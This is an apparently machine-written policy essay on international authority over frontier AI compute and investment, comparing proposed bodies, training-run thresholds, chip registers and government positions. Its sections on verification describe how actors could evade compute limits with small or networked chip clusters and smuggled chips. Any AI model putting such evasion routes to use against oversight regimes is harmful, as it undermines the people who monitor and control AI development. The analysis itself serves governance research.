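# Binding international authority over frontier AI investment and compute: how to design it and what makes it last

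## How AI investment becomes computing power, and what binding authority means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. That work needs compute, the computing power supplied by specialised chips in data centres, and few companies can raise enough capital to pay for it. Several governments, researchers and company leaders want an international body with power over this field. Some of them want it to regulate the capital or the compute, which are easier to find and count than software. Judging such a proposal requires an understanding of how money turns into a model and what it means for an international body to bind a state or a company.

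### From capital to chips

Most of the money comes from four American companies: Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft and Meta. Fitzgerald calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), using the companies' October forecasts, that they expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. Their January forecasts totaled about $640 billion. Amazon plans to spend the most, about $220 billion.

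Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. Goldman Sachs projected that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would spend about $102 billion in 2026, against about $764 billion for the four American companies plus Oracle, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). These figures are second-hand, but their total is close to the $830 billion that the research firm TrendForce forecast in May for the same nine companies, as reported in Evertiq's *AI boom pushes hyperscaler CapEx towards USD 830 billion in 2026* (2026). Europe drew only 5 to 6% of the world's private AI investment in the previous year, according to figures from a European Commission envoy's plan reported in Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China*.

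A company's total capital spending is only a rough gauge of its AI investment. Amazon's total includes warehouses, though its cloud business takes the majority. The totals also leave out money that others put into data centres for a company's use. Meta is providing only 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. A rule that counted only Meta's own capital spending would miss most of that money.

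Until recently profits paid for nearly all of this, but that is changing fast. Over the year to September 2026 the four companies had $62 billion of cash left after capital spending, by Fitzgerald's count, down from $209 billion a year earlier. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* puts the latest quarterly capital spending of the four and Oracle at $230.4 billion, which is $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft's operations brought in enough to cover its spending. Borrowing fills part of the gap. The five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Outside lenders therefore matter more to the buildout than they did two years ago, and a body that wanted to act on capital would have to deal with them as well as with the companies.

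Most of the money then goes on chips and the machines around them. Alphabet put about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest into data centres, which last longer. Very few firms design the chips. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the remainder, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. China has its own chip designer, Huawei, but in *Geopolitics of AI* the research group Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

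At this stage of the chain, the constraint is supply rather than money. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) argues that chip production now limits how fast compute can grow, because new factories take years to build. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late with capacity. Its finance chief, quoted in Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026), said that demand still exceeded supply.

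Chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them is misleading. Analysts instead measure them in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the industry's standard chip a few years ago. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* equates these to 2 million H100s, or two and a half per TPU. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's stock passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. It had reached about 20 million by May, when Josh You (2026) published *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. The compute that chipmakers sell each quarter doubles every nine months.

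H100-equivalents measure raw arithmetic capacity, but a chip's usefulness also depends on its memory and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6 times in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. A treaty ceiling set in H100-equivalents would have missed a good part of that growth.

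### From data centres to models

The chips go into data centres, and the United States hosts 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, by Stanford HAI's count. Data centres also need power, and the world's AI chips already required over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about twice what New York City uses. The largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. A Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. SpaceX plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which would make its spending comparable to that of the four older spenders. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle already held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates.

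Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, buy much of their compute from cloud companies. Frontier developers as a group probably use less than half of the world's compute. This complicates any rule that treats a big data centre as a frontier AI project, because many such sites do other work and one site may serve several developers at once.

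A developer turns compute into a model through a training run, in which thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers inside the model until it predicts its training data well. The size of a run is counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total for a run follows from a short multiplication:

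total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If a developer uses 100,000 of them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of their theoretical speed, a reasonable figure, the run comes to 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000, or about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Half as many chips over 200 days would give the same total. FLOP measure the computation done in a run, so the capacity of a developer's chips has to be measured separately, in H100-equivalents. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that the leading run of 2026 would cost about $1.1 billion, which is small compared with the capital spending that makes it possible.

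A training run produces a file, which anyone who has it can copy and run on far fewer chips than the training took. Capital, chips, data centres and training runs all come before the file exists, and each is a possible point of control, meaning something a rule acts on. In 2025, American developers produced 59 notable models, Chinese developers 35, and European developers, including those in Britain, two, according to Adevărul.

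### Which countries hold the compute

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, and its lead is growing. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, which uses the same data, the American share of new compute was 60 to 63% in 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, but its chips were slower. Europe has less than 5% of world capacity and hopes to reach 15% by 2030, according to Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*. These measures do not match exactly, but they leave perhaps an eighth of the total for all other countries combined.

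Some sources still use an older set of shares, with 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. Abecassis and colleagues used it in November 2025, and The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* repeated it in 2026. The US and Chinese shares come from Epoch AI's May 2025 list of large chip clusters, which was a small sample. The counts Abecassis and colleagues give for October 2025 add up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, when the world's stock was growing toward 15 million. The customs-based figures are the better guide because they cover far more of the chips, and they show a share for China that is about a third lower.

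China's share of computing power is also the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a chip's location does not determine who uses it, since customers can rent many AI supercomputers from abroad. American export rules bar the most advanced chips from going to Chinese companies, but LaC News24 notes that they do not prevent remote use.

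### Three tests of binding authority

Binding authority is the legal power to make decisions that a state or company must obey, whether or not it agreed to them. An international body gets this power when states delegate it, normally in a treaty. But a treaty need not delegate any power, or even set any limits. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which The Korea Times presents as a model for AI, supplied definitions and a forum for comparing data but set no binding limits on the chemicals that destroy ozone. The Montreal Protocol set those limits two years later.

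Three yes-or-no questions will sort most bodies:

1. Can the body decide against a member's wish?
2. Does its decision oblige companies directly, and not only states?
3. Does a breach have a set consequence, one that the rules fix in advance?

A hypothetical Compute Forum has sixty member states. Each year its experts propose a ceiling on the size of training runs, and the members adopt it by majority vote, but only as advice. The answer to the first question is therefore no, because although the majority can outvote the United States or China, the outvoted state does not have to follow the ceiling. Companies do not have to follow it either, and nothing happens to those that ignore it.

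A hypothetical Compute Permit Agency would meet every criterion for binding authority. No company in a member state could switch on a data centre of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents without the agency's permit. A board of governments would vote on each application, and a two-thirds majority could refuse a permit even if the company's own government supported it. The refusal would bind the company directly, without a national law to implement it. If the company went ahead anyway, suppliers in all member states would have to stop selling it chips for three years.

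Small edits to its rules would change that. If each member could veto decisions on its own companies, the agency would fail the first test and lose most of its purpose. If refusals went to governments instead of companies, it would fail the second. It would still bind states, but each refusal would take effect only when a ministry or parliament acted, and either might be slow or unwilling. If the rules replaced the three-year ban with "appropriate measures", the board would have to negotiate the penalty each time, with the offender's government taking part.

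The first test is the most important of the three. A body that needs every member's consent for every decision is a forum for making agreements, however strict its penalties look. Bodies that pass the first test but fail the second are a more serious option, because governments do carry out decisions they voted against.

Even a perfect score would mean little without verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. The low and high estimates of chip smuggling into China differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough to fill a dozen data centres that are each above the agency's threshold.

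### Power on paper and power in use

The tests measure formal power, meaning the power a treaty gives a body. Power in use is what the body gets states and companies to do that they would not have done otherwise, and it can differ widely from formal power. The Permit Agency might approve every application for ten years because nobody on its board dares to refuse a large member. The Forum might have real influence if banks and bond buyers would lend only to companies that kept to its ceiling, since companies that now borrow heavily would then have a strong reason to comply. The ceiling would then be a soft standard, an international rule without legal force that markets or other states may still back with penalties. It would remain effective only as long as lenders cared whether companies complied.

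It is hard to measure from outside how much power an agency actually exercises. An agency that never refuses a permit may approve whatever companies request, or companies may respect it so much that they apply only for what it will allow. Its decisions would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires finding out what companies planned before they applied.

Durability is how long a body keeps real power over its members, and that can end well before anyone dissolves the body. Suppose that in its eighth year the Permit Agency grants its largest member a standing exemption. The agency has survived, since its staff still come to work and its board still meets, but its durability was eight years.

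An international body often loses its power because of a shock, a sudden event that changes what members want from an agreement or can do under it. For AI, this could be a war over Taiwan, a discovery that lets developers train strong models on far fewer chips, or a fall in investment. Analysts expect the large data centre operators to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates*. But in a November Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months. Treaty drafters try to prepare for such events with an escape clause, which lets a member temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving the agreement. They accept that the body will have less power in bad years in the hope of keeping the member.

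### The two directions of authority over investment

An international body with authority over investment can either forbid states to restrict capital or require them to do so. The best-known attempts of recent decades aimed to forbid such restrictions. In the 1990s, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to states in financial trouble, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, sought powers to open up the capital account, which in older IMF usage means cross-border investment and lending, as distinct from payments for trade.

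A body for frontier AI would need the second kind of authority. Amazon already builds data centres without a treaty requiring it to, and the body's purpose would be to restrain some of that building or attach conditions to it. A national law that breaches a member's obligations under the first kind of authority can be required under the second. For example, a body of the first kind would try to limit investment screening, in which a government reviews investments entering or leaving the country and can block them or set conditions, while a body of the second kind might order every member to adopt it.

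Enforcement also differs. A state that breaks a ban on restrictions usually does so by passing a law or issuing an order, and the foreign investors who lose money will complain loudly. A state can break a duty to restrict just by failing to stop a company, which has every reason to keep quiet. The state may also gain a lead over members that obeyed, which gives them a reason to stop obeying. So the record of the 1990s does not transfer directly to AI, and an AI body's task looks harder on these points.

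Capital-account rules and foreign-investment screening would also not apply when an American company builds a data center in Tennessee out of its own profits, because the chips cross a border on their way from Taiwan but no capital does. This gap matters because most of the world's new compute is in the United States.

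## The international bodies proposed for frontier AI and where governments stand

Most current proposals for an international AI body would give it power over safety practice or compute, but not over capital. Proponents differ mainly in what they think the United States and China would accept, so the proposals range from an institution that publishes standards to a regime with inspectors inside every sizeable data centre. They can be compared by what each body could order, whom it would bind, who would decide, and whether its powers would cover investment directly.

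### The leaders' call and a possible UN institution

In September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal with 22 signatures. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists signers from twenty countries and the European Commission. The signers wanted companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

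Such an institution could not give orders, and a state that ignored its standards and stayed away from its meetings would break no rule. The leaders called for "mandatory" testing before release, but they addressed that request to companies, and only a law can make a test mandatory. *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, a news agency report on cash.ch, described the future standards as binding, which goes beyond the leaders' text. The Hindustan Times (2026) noted that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds and any testing regime. They would also have to decide who votes. The call does not mention investment.

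Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The text's commitment to "enable verification" is weaker than this comparison suggests, because it could mean either sending inspectors or publishing a common method for testing models.

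A UN institution would also need a separate arrangement with Taiwan to count chips at TSMC's factories there, because Taiwan is not a UN member. China would probably object to such an arrangement.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, told the news agency that a global agreement is too slow because it takes years to negotiate and companies can carry on as before in the meantime. He said the EU and the US could instead enforce the laws they already have, including those against computer attacks, with prison terms for executives and fines in the billions. His point about timing is fair, but enforcing existing laws does not help with a country that is unwilling to apply them to its own companies, which is the problem an international body is supposed to address.

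### Standards bodies modelled on financial regulators

The most developed plan for a standards body is Trager (2026), published in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December. Trager, who co-directs an AI governance initiative at Oxford, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI. But he thinks states could set up a standards body within months, because they would need only a declaration by leaders or ministers. For example, the G7 used one short paragraph in 1989 to create the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which lists countries with weak rules against money laundering.

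*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) arranged the options for international oversight by how intrusive they would be. In the least intrusive, states report on their own compliance. In the middle option, which Trager favours, an international body checks whether governments have adopted good rules and sometimes whether they enforce them, as FATF and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping do. In the most intrusive, inspectors look for large data centres and enter them.

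Members of Trager's body would agree on safety standards and write them into their own laws. The standards might prohibit models that pose serious biological risks, require companies to accept outside monitoring, or let AI develop its own successors only under close supervision and with a way to stop the process. The body would certify the countries that met its standards and flag the rest. Members could then refuse to buy AI products whose supply chains run through a flagged country, and refuse to sell that country chips, cloud services or the most capable models.

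The standards would be soft but backed by trade penalties. The body could flag a country that objected, but it would have no direct power over companies, and each member would decide how severely to penalize the flagged country. If that country were a large customer, some members would probably do very little.

Trager argues that adoption is easy to check because laws are public. An outsider can find out whether the US government makes companies report AI incidents without visiting the companies. To check whether companies obey the law, the body would use data from compute suppliers and information that leading developers agree to share. When a developer rents its chips, the body can compare the two sources. But Google trains models on its own chips, so both sets of data would come from Google.

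The trade penalties also look weaker against the United States than against most countries. Trager names several suppliers with leverage: the Netherlands for the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, Germany for optics, South Korea for memory, and Japan and Taiwan for chipmaking materials. But most of the chips in American data centres come from Taiwan, so a Dutch refusal to equip factories in Arizona would hardly slow the American buildout. The Dutch would have to withhold machines from Taiwan, or Taiwan would have to withhold chips from the United States, and both governments depend on the United States for their security. Trager expects the United States and China to join anyway if their trading partners do, and much of the plan depends on their doing so.

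Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global body for "technological stability" that would help set rules and limits, according to Reporter.gr's account of Wall Street Journal reporting. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which works through non-binding standards and which Carney chaired in the years after the 2008 financial crisis.

In July, Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, suggested that the United States begin on its own, with government and industry creating a standards body like FINRA, the self-regulator of American stockbrokers. Companies would voluntarily submit models for evaluation up to 30 days before release. Hassabis saw this as a starting point for international standards. Some companies and some Trump officials supported the idea, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of SpaceX told the president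 they opposed it. Meta and SpaceX are two of the biggest spenders on AI, and Nvidia is their main chip supplier. Since all three opposed a voluntary domestic scheme, they would probably also fight a binding international one.

### Agencies modelled on nuclear inspection

In 2025, the AI policy researcher Haydn Belfield proposed an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA. Each state would regulate its own frontier developers, and the agency would monitor and certify the national rules. A companion agreement, which Belfield likens to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar states without certification from importing advanced chips.

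In practice, Belfield's proposal is closer to Trager's body than the nuclear comparison suggests, since both would judge governments and leave them to deal with companies. Belfield's penalty is firmer, because a state without a certificate would automatically lose its chip imports. But it would have less effect on a country that designs its own chips and has a close partner make them.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) proposes a treaty requiring developers above a compute threshold to undergo audits of their models, their security against theft and their internal governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Few other proposals include an order aimed at a single project. Much would depend on which institute gave that order, because each belongs to a government. An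 American institute, for example, might hesitate to stop an American company that was ahead of its Chinese rivals.

Shlomit Wagman, a specialist in financial crime, argued in Fortune in May 2026 that the nuclear comparison is a mistake. Nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable facilities and verifiable tests, Wagman wrote, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that already exists around the world. Wagman preferred finance as a model. The objection is strong for AI in general but weaker for frontier training, because a run on 100,000 chips needs a very large building and a power supply to match, and both are hard to hide. A few dozen chips in an office basement are easier to hide, and the next proposal would require finding those too.

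### A halt led by the United States and China

The strictest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that works on the risk of AI causing human extinction. The agreement is meant to stop progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

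Their main limits apply to training runs:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody could train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need the coalition's approval and would have to accept monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train freely.

The upper limit is very low by current standards. The 100-day run on 100,000 H100s worked out earlier would use about 350 times as much compute. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the agreement would have prevented its developer from training it.

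A second rule is meant to stop secret training. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. In 2025, sixteen H100s cost about $500,000. Taking 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip and 40% of full speed, as before, a cluster of that size does this much work:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

At that rate, a legal cluster would take 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too slow for a forbidden run to be useful. But it would pass 10²² FLOP in 18 days, and could then do work that needs approval without an inspector nearby. Someone could also link several small clusters over the internet, which is slower but might be worth it to a determined government.

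Finding the chips would be the hardest part. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police combine sales records, power-use data, whistleblower tips and short-notice inspections. On Epoch AI's median estimate, enough chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 to build more than 41,000 clusters of the permitted size. A coalition that included China would have the help of the Chinese police, provided that the Chinese government wanted to find the chips.

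Limits on training would also become less effective over time, because better algorithms get more capability from the same number of FLOP. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Restrictions on research would intrude much further into ordinary life than rules on data centres, because a researcher could break them using only a laptop.

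An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The council would be small so that it could change the rules quickly. The authors doubt that anything less than a joint, global halt would last. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The coalition could use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against countries that refused to join, and if necessary it would disrupt their projects.

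Whether the council passes the first test of binding authority, the power to decide against a member's wish, depends on the member. It could never overrule the United States or China, because two equal members cannot outvote each other. Other countries would have to obey its decisions without a vote.

The agreement would probably affect investment more than any other proposal here, though it does not restrict capital. Companies could still run existing models on monitored chips, but much of the money now going into larger models would lose its purpose. Scher and colleagues accept that industry and financial markets would bear costs and that the United States would give up its lead. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist.

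### Joint projects and shared compute

*AI 2040: Plan A* also gives the central role to the United States and China, but through a consortium. If they are equal partners, either could block a decision, as in the council.

Another design would have an international organisation own compute and borrow its decision rules from the European Coal and Steel Community, whose High Authority could bind companies in six countries in the 1950s. The organisation could stop a training run by refusing to provide chips. It could not do this to a company with its own chips, so its power would depend on its share of the world's compute.

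A large share of the world's AI chips would be expensive. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $31,000 per H100, a tenth of the stock in May 2026 would have cost over $60 billion, not counting buildings or power. Newer chips do the same work for less, but the stock keeps growing. The organisation would be investing, by buying chips with its members' money, but it would have no say over what Amazon or Alibaba spent.

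| Proposal | What the body could order | Whom it would bind | Who would decide | Direct power over investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' UN institution | Nothing; it would set standards and convene states | Nobody | UN members, under rules not yet written | None |
| Trager's standards body | Safety standards for national law, with flags for countries that fall short | States, through trade penalties | Member governments | None |
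| Belfield's agency | National AI rules that meet its standard, as a condition for importing chips | States | The agency, which would certify each state | None |
| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | Audits above a compute threshold, and pauses | Developers | A network of national safety institutes | None |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Training limits, chip monitoring and research restrictions | States, and through them companies and researchers | A US-China council at first | None |
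| Shared compute organisation | Conditions for using its own chips | Its users | Members, under Coal and Steel Community rules | Only over its own purchases |

None of these bodies could tell a private company how much to invest or forbid a bank from lending to it. The designs of Scher, Scholefield and Belfield would restrict compute by limiting training runs or chips. The shared organisation would control only the compute it owned. The leaders' institution and Trager's body would deal with safety practice, although Trager's penalties could cut off a country's supply of chips.

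Companies could still borrow money and build data centres while an international body restricted how they used them. Each new data centre would add to the number of investors who wanted looser rules, which would make the limits harder to enforce.

### The United States

The United States, which has most of the world's compute, has refused to put it under international authority. Donald Trump announced the refusal at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the day after the leaders' call, as AFP reported in Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). A day later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that the speed of progress was no reason to halt AI or to confine it within new structures of global governance.

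Trump's tone softened in the autumn. Reuters reported in early November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed any form of robust regulation.

The administration has been more willing to intervene at home. The White House accord on AI is voluntary, so it would fail all three tests of binding authority, but the government has also used export controls. In the summer of 2026 these forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, according to *Fortune* (2026). Officials then judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full release and offer it in restricted tiers. *Fortune* criticized the government for doing this with few rules and little transparency.

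The US government therefore already uses binding power over frontier AI, and the companies complied. It objects to sharing that power. This is somewhat encouraging for treaty designers, because a treaty that worked through national governments could use existing means of enforcement in the United States, where they matter most.

### The companies' calls for pacing

Several company leaders have asked for more than their government will accept. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause, but argued that the world should have the option of slowing down and that competition prevents any company or country from doing so alone.

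The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that the signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers disagree about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a plan is better than panic in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like the companies to start designing the tools themselves before the government becomes involved.

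In September Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk called for AI development to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The leaders' call of the same month did not ask for a slowdown. Later in September Altman and Amodei spoke at the UN in favour of a global organisation to set AI standards. Altman argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Amodei proposed an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and evaluation systems to track AI progress worldwide.

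The two men propose an organisation that sets standards, which could not slow anyone down, so their proposal falls well short of their own warnings. They may think governments would agree to nothing stronger. Musk's position is harder to understand, since he had opposed Hassabis's much weaker scheme only weeks earlier.

### China and its talks with the United States

China did not sign the leaders' call either. It has its own proposal, a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang put forward in Shanghai in July 2025. China has presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and give developing countries better access to AI, neither of which requires limiting Chinese companies.

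China has been willing to talk to the United States directly. On 20 September 2026, four days before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, senior officials of the two countries met and pledged further talks on AI safety, *The Straits Times* reported. Axios reported that month that the two governments had agreed to an AI dialogue. After the presidents met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting said that AI should always stay under human control.

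This suggests that the two-government council Scher and colleagues propose fits the way the two governments already deal with each other better than a UN institution would. None of it gives an outside body any authority, however. Trager is more doubtful, and describes the governments' cooperation on safety so far as weak and overshadowed by mutual distrust.

### The other governments

As of 22 September, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the leaders' call on frontier AI control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). France joined two days later. Most of the signers use AI that others build, and together they received at most 18% of the compute added since 2022.

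In November, French president Emmanuel Macron organised another declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting.

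The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The companies also promised outside testing and a way to shut their models down. But they agreed on no shared risk limits, and the French group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties.

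Britain and Japan stand between the two camps. cash.ch's *KI-Risiken* reported that their prime ministers joined Macron's meeting but did not sign the declaration. Japan's Sanae Takaichi favours closer technical exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, which leaves little room for a body with common binding rules. Britain's Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. Britain also promised closer cooperation with Norway on compute, AI security and international governance in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

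The G20 would suit Burnham's purpose better than the September list in one respect, because the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, so either country could block the agreement there.

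## Choosing what to control: capital, chips, data centres or training runs

A rule on frontier AI can apply to the money that pays for it, the chips, the data centres that hold them, or the training runs. Money is the easiest to count, but counting it reveals little about what a company is building. Most proposals aim to limit training runs, but nobody can see one from outside the data centre. Chips are harder to count than money but easier to observe than training runs, and governments already control them more tightly than the other three.

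### Capital

A capital rule might require a company to get approval before it spent more than $5 billion a year on AI infrastructure, or forbid banks to lend for a data centre without a permit. Large listed companies publish quarterly accounts, so an inspector could see total spending well, but the accounts show much less about what the money bought.

A ban on lending for data centres would also fail to stop much building, because money is interchangeable. Suppose a company earns $60 billion and plans to spend it on warehouses and payments to shareholders, while borrowing $40 billion for data centres. If lenders may no longer finance data centres, the company can pay for them from its earnings and borrow for the warehouses instead. It builds what it planned, and every loan complies with the ban. To prevent this, the body would have to limit the company's total borrowing or spending, and would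 then be regulating warehouses too.

The recent rise in borrowing has made limits on finance only somewhat stronger, because the largest spenders still cover most of their capital spending with cash from their operations. Developers without a profitable parent company depend much more on outside investors, so the limits would hit newcomers hardest. The limits would not affect a military project that a government funded from its own budget.

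Governments usually control investment at the border, where a foreign buyer or a foreign target gives them a reason to step in. When a company spends its retained profits at home, no capital crosses a border, so governments don't have that reason. To control this spending, an international body would need authority over how companies use their own money at home, which the United States does not itself exercise over AI.

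The United States does control American investment in rival countries. Its outbound investment programme, in force since January 2025, covers American stakes in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. For AI, the current rules ban investments in systems for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use and in systems trained with very high compute, require investors to report some others, and leave the rest unrestricted. The Treasury received roughly 100 reports in about 21 months, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). That is a small number, but it excludes deals that investors dropped because of the rules.

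Congress gave the outbound investment programme its own statute, the COINS Act, in December 2025. The act did not change the rules immediately but requires the Treasury to issue new regulations by March 2027, as HSF Kramer's *Codifying the outbound investment security program* (2026) explains. The Treasury published its proposal in October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. The existing rules apply in the meantime, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026).

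The proposal would drop the compute thresholds and ban covered investments in any company from the listed countries that develops any kind of AI. The Treasury's reason was that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models", as quoted in Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). The proposal uses the term "super intelligence" because a September executive order requires it, but the definition covers factory robots, self-driving cars and products built on someone else's model. Holland & Knight expect the ban to reach most Chinese companies that sell anything with AI in it. There would still be exceptions for some public securities and for bank lending.

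A flat ban makes sense for a government that wants no American money in a rival's AI industry and accepts that robot makers will be hurt too. An international body could not copy it, because its members want to keep investing in AI. It would need a threshold that separates dangerous projects from ordinary ones, and the Treasury has just given up on setting one.

For inbound investment, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign stakes in American businesses. The government is trying to speed up these reviews. In February 2026, the Department of the Treasury's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) asked for comments on the programme and on ways to streamline the process.

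### Chips

A chip rule would require a licence for each sale or transfer of an advanced chip, and probably a register that tracked each chip from the factory to the scrapyard. Inspectors could start at the factories, because there are few of them. According to Ansari's survey of control methods, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make the more advanced kinds of chip in 2023. Customs records show where many of the chips go next, and an inspector inside a data centre can count the chips there.

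Chips already in use are harder to track. A register started in 2027 would have to find chips equivalent to some 20 million H100s that companies had installed by May 2026, including smuggled ones. It would also do little to constrain a country that made its own chips and stayed outside the agreement.

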